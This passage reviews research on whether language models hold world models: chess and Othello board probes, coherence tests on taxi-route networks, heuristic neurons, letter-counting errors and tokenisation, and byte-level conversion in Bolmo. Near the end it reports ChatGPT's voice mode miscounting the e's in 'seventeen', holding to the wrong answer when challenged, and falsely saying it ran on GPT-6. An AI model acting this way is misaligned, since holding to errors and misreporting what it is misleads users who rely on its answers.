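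Few published studies have tried to read a chess position directly from a general-purpose model. The clearest attempt is in Modenbach (2026), *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, which is mainly about how a model's choice between two likely tokens relates to its activations. Modenbach trained 737 linear probes on each of two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral Small 3.1, without giving either model extra chess training. Each probe answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. The positions came from random legal games, selected so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common and guessing would score about 50%.

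The median probe accuracy was 96.6% for Qwen and 88.7% for Mistral, and the worst probes scored 82.5% and 76.0%. This is evidence that the models' activations contain information about where the pieces are, but it is much weaker than the evidence from Karvonen's networks, though the percentages look similar. In ordinary positions, a given piece is usually absent from a given square. If it is there in one position out of 50, a probe that is right 96.6% of the time whether or not the piece is there will raise about 1.7 false alarms for every piece it finds, so such probes could not reliably reconstruct a whole board.

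Modenbach also reports no comparison with an untrained network and no test of whether editing the model's internal board changes its moves. The comparison matters because the prompt contains the game in PGN. If "Nf3" appears in the record, a knight is likely to be on f3 for a while afterwards, so a probe might do well by detecting that the text mentions the move. To rule this out, the study would need a baseline like Garg's for Othello, which measured how much of the board simple facts about the record could predict. The study suggests that general-purpose models have a partial representation of the board, but it doesn't establish that this representation affects their moves.

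One of the paper's examples shows why the distinction matters. The prompt gives a game of 18 moves by each side and asks the model to think step by step, and the model begins by writing out the position. It lists black bishops on f5 and e4, but these are both squares that one bishop occupied before moving to g6. It also lists a white bishop on both b2 and e5, though a single bishop moved from b2 to e5, and it leaves out White's queen. A model could produce this list by copying squares from the game record without removing the ones the pieces have left. It could also hold a more accurate board in its activations and fail to write it down. Probing the activations while the model writes its list could help distinguish these explanations.

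## Whether a readable board amounts to a model of the game

Researchers can read and edit a representation of the board inside some networks trained on games, but a model of a game also has to cover what can happen next from each position. Some researchers argue that networks with a readable board state still don't cover this, and that high rates of legal moves make the failure hard to notice.

### Same position, same future

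*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a toy version of Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. A program with no information about the board could give each column a probability of one in seven on every turn. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, the program's moves would be legal in more than 99% of possible positions, because few positions have a full column.

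Testing more than one move ahead reveals the program's flaw. Suppose column 3 has room for two more discs on one board and only one on another. Every column is a legal next move on both boards, but playing column 3 twice in a row is legal only on the first. Vafa and colleagues therefore use two measures that compare whole continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

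Different move sequences can lead to the same position. For example, playing column 1 and then 2 leaves the same position as playing 2 and then 1, so the same continuations are legal afterwards. The compression score is the share of such pairs of sequences for which the network accepts the same continuations.

Distinction concerns sequences *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to different positions. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂, such as "3, 3" in the example, and let *L*(*s*) be the continuations that the network accepts after *s*. Then

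recall = |*B* ∩ (*L*(*s*₁) \ *L*(*s*₂))| / |*B*|,

which is the share of *B* that the network accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct. The program that ignores the board gets a perfect compression score, because it accepts everything everywhere, but its recall is zero.

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues, and to transformers that they trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride in the training data lists a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The rides followed the shortest route, the shortest route under simulated traffic, or a random route:

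| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These scores are evidence about world models in the behavioural sense, which requires coherence. In Othello they match the evidence from activations. The network trained on random games comes close to a coherent model of the game, and researchers can read and edit the board in its activations. The network trained on championship games does not come close, and its board was also harder to read.

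The taxi networks are better evidence that a network can have a readable state without a coherent world model. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the random-route network 99% of the time, and nearly all the turns the network proposed were legal. Yet for half the states tested, the network treated two routes to the same place differently. This doesn't show that a network can have a causal state representation without a coherent world model, because the evidence for the location comes only from a probe.

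### Forced detours

To see whether incoherence matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues sometimes overruled the networks. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let it continue from there. These are the shares of games and rides that stayed legal to the end:

| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
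| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The results in the 1% column are worse than they look. The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, some 68% of rides would have none. The network completed 69%, so hardly any ride with a detour can have succeeded. The same calculation for Othello, with 60 moves to a game, suggests that the championship network completed only about a quarter of the games that had a detour.

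The detours also answer a possible objection to the compression and distinction scores. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a network trained to predict good moves cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. The championship network may therefore give a legal blunder a probability below 1%, which the scoring treats as a rejection. But after a detour, the network's top-ranked move was often illegal, and imitating strong players doesn't explain that.

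A lack of data doesn't fully explain the incoherence either. The taxi data included 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes with traffic and 91 million random ones. The traffic version had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route version, and a larger network, but was no more coherent. Random routes probably help because they show many ways of reaching the same intersection and many legal ways of leaving it.

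One reply is that human knowledge is patchy too. Someone who drives across a city every day may still draw its streets at the wrong angles. This is a fair reply to the false streets on the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-route network's directions, although they also showed that the map was much worse than random slips at the same rate would produce. But it poorly explains the shortest-route network's failures on detours, because an ordinary driver can get around a closed street.

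Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed matched in only 21% of cases. A mismatch on any one of five test clues counted as a failure. All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier.

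### How exact a model has to be

The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the network, and the pair failed if the network accepted even one turn after one route but not the other. If each continuation has 25 turns, a network that treated the two routes alike on 99.9% of turns, with independent errors, would still fail about half the pairs. The random-route network's score of 0.50 could therefore come from rare disagreements, and that network scored 100% when continuations were one turn long. But the Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on a test of the same design, so the standard can be met.

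The taxi result also depends on how researchers train the network. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a standard transformer on six passes through the random-route data instead of one. Compression rose to 0.65, and the share of valid routes when detours replaced 75% of turns rose from 74% to 85%. They then added a second training task, predicting the network's next activations from only its current activations and the next turn. This rewards the network for keeping a compact state that each turn updates, which is closer to the updatable record that Marcus asks for. Compression rose to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under detours rose to 95%.

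Training a network to predict several turns at once also brought the detour figure to 95% but left compression at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this kind of training did improve compression on the taxi data, so its effect on coherence is unsettled.

Balogh and Jelasity applied a harsher standard to chess, calling a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. To find counterexamples, they had an opponent always pick the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. None of their 24 networks was sound. One of them, trained on ten million random games, broke the rules in 97.2% of games against this opponent, 67.3% against a random mover, and 17.2% against an opponent that played the legal moves the network rated highest.

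Human games were not worse training data here, although they had seemed to be in Othello. A network trained on 16 million Lichess games broke the rules in only 10.7% of games against the random mover. Part of the difference may be that it plays well enough to checkmate a random mover quickly, which leaves it fewer chances to break the rules.

A person who knows the rules perfectly but plays blindfold would probably fail the soundness test, which a program with a board array would pass. The test therefore shows that these networks lack the reliability of an explicit world model, but it is less informative about whether they have a useful, imperfect one. Balogh and Jelasity also cite a 1967 result that no method can learn from examples alone to produce all and only the valid sequences, even for fairly simple formal languages. Since exact recovery is too much to expect, the size of the errors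 and the conditions that cause them matter more than their existence.

### What a network carries over to a new task

A person who understands Othello can use that understanding for more than choosing moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of networks trained to predict moves. They gave the networks a little further training on a new task, then examined how the networks generalized to unfamiliar cases.

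For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 labelled move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Random labels have no right answer for boards outside the training set, so the researchers measured only consistency. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same label to any two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

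The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical network with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore gave the transformer no advantage on either measure, although its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. In a related test, the researchers trained another kind of network, Mamba, to write out the board. It often got discs wrong, but the faulty board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

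This is the most serious evidence against the Othello networks, but the task's labels have no connection with the game, and a network that represents both the board and the order of the moves can use either to fit 100 examples. In the same study, earlier training improved the transformer's accuracy on tasks that depend more naturally on the board, from 75.4% to 95.6% at identifying which colour had more discs and from 85.5% to 96.5% at comparing Black's discs in the top and bottom halves of the board.

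A network can also confuse boards with the same legal moves while having a representation of the board that causally affects its predictions. Hazineh and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's last two layers no longer use the board, so a new task that builds on those layers would naturally inherit their emphasis on legal moves. The labelling test is therefore best understood as a demanding test of coherence, which measures whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new.

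The study's other main example comes from physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used software to search for a short formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, all of them wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

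o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did poorly on a small version of this test as well. They received a planet's path with ten values of the force and had to fill in the rest, but the prompt did not say that the values were forces. This tests whether a model recognises a law from a few numbers, which is harder than applying one it has been told to use.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the data was entered into the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the input did not indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. The network learned only an imprecise map of space, so it could not calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network more robust.

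What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. In effect, the network using 100 positions continued an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler might have done, while the network using two calculated a force, as Isaac Newton would have. The network using 100 positions made better predictions.

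Since Liu and colleagues relied on probes, their result concerns which states can be read from the network, not whether the network uses them. It still weakens the inference that a network without a Newtonian model has no model at all. Kepler's ellipses are a real model of planetary motion, even though they don't describe forces. A test for one particular world model can miss another that works just as well for the training task.

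### A board built from many small rules

A network can also arrive at the right board by a method very different from the game's written rules. In 2024, a team that examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT concluded that the network probably uses a "bag of heuristics", a large set of separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that outputs one number, which is high when some condition holds.

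*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives the example of a neuron that pushes the network's internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4 when the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sensible because a disc placed on A4 often flips others in that row. But the neuron's output doesn't depend on the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the result. It also covers only that row, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other neurons.

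Many such rules combine to form the model's representation of the board, each adding evidence for or against a possible state of a square. A probe applied at each layer shows a square's state changing back and forth before it mostly settles around the fifth layer. Other neurons then detect patterns that make a move legal, for instance an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

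*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested this account on a larger scale. In one layer, short sets of yes-or-no conditions predicted the output of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the conditions, but much less accurately when they removed the neurons. Disabling the neurons for one pattern lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when another pattern did. The modest difference suggests that other mechanisms contribute. The paper also cites work on circuits that carry flips across the board and do not consist of local rules, so the network probably uses more than a bag of heuristics.

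The 2024 team suggested that the network's rare illegal moves might be cases that its rules handle badly, but did not test this. Garg found that Othello-GPT's predicted move was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that followed a missed turn. The game record doesn't mark missed turns, so the network has to work out from the board that a player had no legal move anywhere, and rules that each cover a few squares may do this less reliably.

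Whether many small rules can make up a world model depends partly on what they are compared with. Othello's rule for legal moves can be written out square by square as a list of 1,036 patterns, and a move is legal if at least one of its patterns is on the board. Neurons in three of Othello-GPT's layers match about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. A set of neurons that matched all of them accurately would be the rule itself, stored in pieces. The model's rules for flipping discs fit the word "heuristic" better, since some are wrong on their own and depend on others to correct them.

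Small local steps are also normal in fast parallel computation. In an electronic circuit that adds numbers, each component performs a trivial operation on a few signals, and only the circuit as a whole adds. The comparison is limited, because engineers can prove that an adder works for every input, and nobody has proved the same for Othello-GPT.

Othello-GPT completes its board only in the middle layers. In a transformer, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so the early layers can't use the completed board from the previous move, and the model recomputes the position at every turn. Applying many rules at once may be one of the few ways to do that in eight layers.

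The heuristics are a further reason to deny that the network has an explicit world model, but they don't count against a causal state representation, which doesn't depend on how the network arrived at the board. Whether the network has a coherent world model depends on how well the heuristics work together in unfamiliar games. The network trained on random games made only legal moves in at least 96% of games at every rate of detours tested, even when each detour was the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability.

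## What letter-counting errors depend on

Language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", even though the question contains the whole word, whereas working out a chess position from a move record requires following the whole game. A tokeniser turns the word into a few numbers before the network runs, so the model never receives the letters. This is the common explanation for the errors, but it doesn't show that the model can't count the letters.

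### Counting as a sum over tokens

GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. These pieces contain one, zero and two r's, so a model that had learned how each is spelled could add the counts and get 3. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*. The counts are then zero, one and two, which also add up to 3. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, print the split as "str", "raw" and "berry", which must be a mistake because those pieces spell "strrawberry", with four r's.

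Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves the general rule. Let κ(*z*) be the text that a token *z* stands for, and let #ₐ(*x*) be the number of times the letter *a* occurs in a text *x*. If joining the texts of the tokens gives back the word, then

#ₐ(κ(*z*₁ … *z*ₙ)) = #ₐ(κ(*z*₁)) + … + #ₐ(κ(*z*ₙ)).

Each occurrence of a letter lies in exactly one token, so adding up the letter's counts in a word's tokens gives its count in the word. A vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle store how many of each letter every token contains, and it would not need to store the order of the letters. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so a table covering 26 letters would have about 5.2 million entries, most of them zero.

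Boman shows that counting is possible, but not that any model has learned to do it. The number that stands for "berry" contains no information about the word's spelling, so the model has to learn the spelling from other text. It also has to learn many spellings more than once, because versions of a word with capitals or a leading space have their own tokens. Rabe and colleagues find "apple" 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary.

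Conde and colleagues showed that a model can learn to count letters without a new tokeniser. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 English words. They then trained it further on a separate set of 7,790 words, each labelled with its number of r's, and the error rate on the test words fell to 0.74%. Errors in counting m's also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%, although the training labels covered only r's. GPT-4o had probably already learned which tokens contain an m but often failed to use this knowledge. Some of the gain may also come from learning which answers are common, since many English words have no m. Errors in counting a's hardly changed, so the model had not learned a fully general method.

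### Which words models get wrong

If models miscounted letters mainly because tokens hide a word's spelling, errors should depend heavily on how the tokeniser splits the word. Fu and colleagues tested this by asking eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. A model failed on a word if it got any letter's count wrong. GPT-4o did best, failing on 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

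Rare words were no harder than common ones, which suggests that the models weren't recalling stored counts for whole words. The number of repeated letters predicted errors best, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.72 depending on the model, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. The scoring exaggerates the effect of word length, since a longer word usually has more letters to get wrong. A model that counted each letter correctly 97.7% of the time would fail on 17% of words with eight different letters. The error rates for single letters don't have this problem, and they also rose steeply when a letter occurred more than once.

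The models seldom reported letters that were not in the word. They usually identified which letters it contained, but not how many times each occurred. This suggests a plausible explanation for the well-known error of counting two r's in "strawberry". A model that represented only whether each token contains an r would add 1 + 0 + 1 and get 2.

Fu and colleagues' results count against this explanation. They compared letters that occur twice in a word, either both times in one token or once in each of two tokens. A model that knew only whether each token contained the letter would miscount the first kind and count the second correctly, but the error rates were similar. Such a model would also never overcount, so it could not have found three b's in "blueberry".

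A preference for common answers fits the pattern better. Of the eight different letters in "strawberry", seven occur only once, so a model that can't work out the count will often be right if it answers "one". When a letter occurred two or three times, most of the wrong answers that Fu and colleagues found were too low. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Gemma and Qwen models gave one fixed answer, typically "1", to the great majority of questions. Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts, so the preference is not universal.

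This makes average accuracy hard to interpret, because a model can score well on ordinary words without doing much counting. The largest test, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), sampled 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large text collection and built four kinds of question from them. It tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 3. The models had to reply with only a number, which ruled out written reasoning. The last three columns show how strongly correct answers correlated with three properties, averaged over the models. A negative number means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

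| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | 89.5% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 64.7% | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | 63.1% | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

The "strawberry" question is an example of the task in the first row, which was the easiest. As in Fu and colleagues' study, the true count and word length predicted errors better than the number of tokens did. But none of the three predicts errors well. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

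Mistral-7B counted a single letter correctly 71.7% of the time, but this average can mislead. Its accuracy fell as the true count rose, with a stronger negative correlation (−0.53) than any other model's. A bias towards small answers would produce this pattern.

Tokenisation mattered more when models had to find a letter's position. In "strawberry", the b is at position 5, counting from 0. To work this out from the tokens, a model has to add the lengths of "str" and "aw" and know that the b comes first in "berry". It therefore needs to know the order of the letters in a token as well as how many of each there are. On both position tasks, the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors was the length of the token that contained the letter. The model tended to make more errors when that token was longer, with correlations of about −0.25.

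### Why studies of tokenisation disagree

Tokenisation could still contribute to counting errors, even though the errors correlate only weakly with the number of tokens. Long words tend to have more tokens, and their letters are also harder to count. If splitting a word into smaller pieces made counting easier, this benefit could cancel the effect of length and leave a correlation near zero. To separate the two effects, researchers need to test the same word with different splits.

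Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested language models on 500 English words, splitting each word into single letters and leaving the rest of the prompt in its normal tokens. The models did not count noticeably better, and some did worse. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation is not the cause of the errors.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B, which did better on a set of spelling-related tasks, including letter counting, when it received text letter by letter. The choice of words may explain part of the difference. The counting task in *Broken Tokens?* used only words and fragments that are normally a single token, where the usual tokenisation hides the most about spelling, and asked about the most common letter. Xu and Ma used ordinary dictionary words, many of which a tokeniser would already have split into several tokens, and chose the letter at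 random.

Splitting a word into letters also creates a new difficulty, because a model trained on ordinary tokens has rarely seen words in that form. Xu and Ma found no overall benefit from splitting, but the unfamiliar format could have cancelled out a gain from making the letters visible. Byte-level models allow a fairer comparison because they are trained on text in this form.

Xu and Ma also reject two other explanations. One is that models have seen too little text written as separate letters. When they spelled out film reviews this way, models could still tell positive reviews from negative ones nearly as well as before. So the models can read separated letters, but they might still lack practice at counting them, which judging a review doesn't require.

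The other explanation, suggested by theoretical work, is that counting gets harder as the number of different letters grows. When Xu and Ma kept word length fixed, the number of different letters made no clear difference to GPT-4o or Llama 3. Accuracy fell when words grew beyond about ten letters, which agrees with the other studies.

*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) treats tokenisation as crucial, but it tests arbitrary strings of letters rather than ordinary words. It compares strings that the tokeniser merges into groups of two to four letters with versions in which each letter is a separate item. A model can't have learned the spelling of an arbitrary string, as it might have for a common word, so it depends much more on knowing how each token is spelled. Uzan and Pinter object that inserting separators also makes the text longer and less like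 the model's training data. Both positions may be right if tokenisation matters a great deal for arbitrary strings and less for short, ordinary words.

The newest evidence is from *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026), which gave eight open models English words and random strings of the same lengths. One task was to count all the letters in a string. With reasoning off and no worked examples, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that were a single token and 46.2% for those with six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to tokenisation, but words with more tokens are also longer, and their main analysis doesn't hold length constant.

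They also point out that random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens. This comparison has the same flaw. Random strings average 1.9 letters per token and English words average 3.2, so at four tokens, a random string has about eight letters and an English word has about thirteen.

Comparing English and random inputs of equal length gives more convincing evidence. The two differed significantly in only 25 of the benchmark's 197 comparisons, but the random inputs were easier in 23 of those. Models should be more familiar with English words, so the random strings were plausibly easier because their tokens are smaller. Larger tokens therefore seem to make the tasks harder, though in most comparisons the effect was too small to detect.

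Models can also miscount items that aren't hidden inside tokens. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items separated by a delimiter, such as a row of a's with commas between them. Where they could determine the length at which a model lost count, it was typically about 50 items and never more than 627. Beyond that length, many answers were round numbers or exactly 100 too low. This limit can't explain the "strawberry" error, because the word has only three r's, far fewer than the number of items at which these models lose count.

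### Letter counting in late 2026

None of these letter-counting tests covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. *SyntaxBench* includes recent models, but only open ones with up to 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy at giving a word's length after four worked examples rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Extracting the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words was much harder, and the best model succeeded only 6.75% of the time.

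In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested larger models on ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters, none of them plain letter counting. In one, the model has to work out the final text from a record of keystrokes that includes backspaces. GPT-4 never got this right, while GPT-5, which reasons in writing, always did. In another, the model has to find five stones in a row on a text diagram of the board game Gomoku. On diagonal lines, GPT-4 was right 34% of the time and GPT-5 94%. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 42% to 97%.

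Some of the misread chess positions described earlier may have the same cause as errors in spelling tasks. One token can contain several stones in a Gomoku diagram, and a token in a FEN string may likewise cover several squares. Reasoning doesn't remove every difficulty, since GPT-5 aligned the columns correctly in only 36% of the tables it had to draw.

The best-known recent miscount came from ChatGPT's voice mode. In a video posted on 13 September 2026, a content creator called Husk asked it how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three, spelled the word correctly with four e's, and kept to its answer when Husk objected. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the voice also said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that it was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live can pass questions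 that need search or reasoning to another model, but the employee said it hadn't done so here.

The video shows a failure in a current product, GPT-Live-1, which Gizmodo calls OpenAI's flagship voice model, so it isn't evidence about GPT-6. Letters being hidden from the model can't fully explain the failure, because the model had just spelled out the word. It either miscounted the four e's or kept its first answer, as ChatGPT did with "blueberry".

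"Strawberry" has become a poor test word. Rabe and colleagues observe that many models have improved on the standard question, but recent ones still make mistakes on small variations of it. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, though a few chosen examples can't establish how common it is. Memorising text from the web wouldn't guarantee a correct answer, because the web contains many copies of the wrong answer too, and ChatGPT was still answering "two" in December 2025.

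A better test would compare famous words with obscure ones that have the same length, number of tokens and repeated letters. Fu and colleagues found that common words were no easier than rare ones, which suggests that models don't usually answer from memory. But they tested models from 2024 and measured how often a word appears in text, not how often people have used it to test a chatbot. Their prompt also used "strawberry" as its worked example, with the correct count of three r's.

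## What happens when a model is given the letters

If models miscount letters because they receive tokens instead of letters, a model that receives the letters should make far fewer mistakes. Byte-level models are a fairer test of this than split words, but researchers have usually trained them from scratch, so they differ from leading models in much more than their input. A paper published in *Nature* in October 2026 offers a closer comparison by describing "byteification", a way to convert an existing model into a byte-level one. According to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the conversion takes under 1% of the training a byte-level model normally needs.

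### How byteification works

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, the preprint of this work, converted Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The result, Bolmo, processes text as follows:

1. Each byte gets a vector. The researchers add to it the original model's vector for the longest token that ends at that byte.
2. A small new network, the local encoder, goes through the bytes in order and adds information from earlier bytes to each vector.
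3. A new boundary predictor compares each byte with the next one and decides whether a group of bytes ends there. It learns to copy the original tokeniser's divisions, so "strawberry" might again become "str", "aw" and "berry".
4. The vector for the last byte of each group goes into the original model's layers, which the researchers kept. These layers process groups as they used to process tokens.
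5. Bolmo adds the output of those layers back to the vectors for the bytes. A second small network, the local decoder, then predicts the next byte and whether a group ends after it.

In the first stage of training, the original layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to reproduce Olmo 3's behaviour. In the second, the whole network trains on 39.3 billion tokens of text, as counted by Olmo 3's tokenizer, so that the original layers can learn to use the information about letters.

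Most of Bolmo's computation therefore still runs on groups of letters about the size of tokens, and only the small networks at either end handle individual letters. This makes Bolmo a good test of whether access to letters helps an existing model, but a weaker test of how a model would turn out if every layer worked on single letters.

### Spelling practice or visible letters

何 (2026) reports in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進* that Bolmo scored 78.1 on character tasks, such as spelling and reversing words, compared with 54.3 for Olmo 3. The team also converted Qwen3 and Llama 3 into models called Bwen and Blama. 何 says these also improved greatly on character tasks but does not give their scores. All three converted models nearly matched the originals in general ability, though they were slightly less likely to write working code on the first attempt. The largest had about 8 billion parameters.

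The gain of 24 points looks like strong evidence that hidden letters were the problem. But Bolmo's training text also included exercises in spelling words, reversing them, and swapping, deleting or replacing their letters. These made up only about 0.04% of the text and used none of the words in the English test, but they practised the same skills. To separate the two effects, Minixhofer and colleagues gave the ordinary Olmo 3 the same extra training, exercises included, without converting it to bytes. The preprint's scores, which differ slightly from the later ones, were:

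| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Character tasks, average | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| – English (CUTE) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| – several languages (EXECUTE) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Coding | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |

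Extra training alone accounts for 15.0 of the 19.1 points that Bolmo gained on character tasks, so the conversion to bytes added at most about four. Some of the gain from training may come from learning what the test questions look like, but the training exercises were entirely in English and scores in other languages rose nearly as much.

The extra training also explains most of Bolmo's losses elsewhere. Olmo 3 became worse at mathematics after extra training even when it kept its tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Olmo 3 solved 49.0% at the first attempt, Olmo 3 with extra training solved 42.4%, and Bolmo solved 40.6%. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Bolmo did better than both, which is why its overall coding score is slightly higher.

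Giving models the letters without practice did not help much either. Minixhofer and colleagues found that byte-level models did not pick up these skills during their short training unless it included the exercises. Three earlier byte-level models of about the same size, EvaByte, TFree-Hat and BLT, scored between 47.3 and 49.3 on the character tasks, below the unmodified Olmo 3. This shows that a model can have every letter in its input and still be bad at spelling tasks. It doesn't show that bytes are a disadvantage, because the three models had probably seen much less text than Olmo 3.

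### Why spelling is slow to learn from tokens

It may seem odd that so few exercises could make such a difference to a model that had already read trillions of words. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, offer an explanation, which is that ordinary text contains very little evidence about how its words are spelled. They put this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If *C* is the spelling of a word and *X* is the text around it, then

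*I*(*X*; *C*) = E[log( *p*(*x*, *c*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*c*)) )],

where E is the average over the text. This is zero when the surrounding text gives no clue to the spelling. A word's spelling is fixed by the word itself, but people seldom write that "strawberry" contains three r's, because any reader can see it. Cosma and colleagues conclude that *I*(*X*; *C*) is close to zero, and they compare spelling to commonsense facts that nobody bothers to state.

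The formula doesn't quite capture this idea. The words "and cream" make "strawberries" a likely word before them, and the word determines its spelling, so the surrounding text does carry information about *C*. But ordinary text lacks evidence connecting the number that stands for a token with the letters inside it. The argument works if it is about that connection, and it explains why a small number of spelling exercises can help so much.

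To study how a network learns the connection between tokens and letters, Cosma and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involve whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve involve letters, such as removing every r from a sentence. None involves counting. Each sentence consists of 16 "words", which are random strings of four, six or eight letters, each with its own token. Single letters also have tokens, so a word with a letter removed is spelled out in single-letter tokens. The network has to learn from many such examples which letters each token contains.

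Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies or longer tokens, which fits Uzan and Pinter's finding that models are worse at locating letters in longer tokens.

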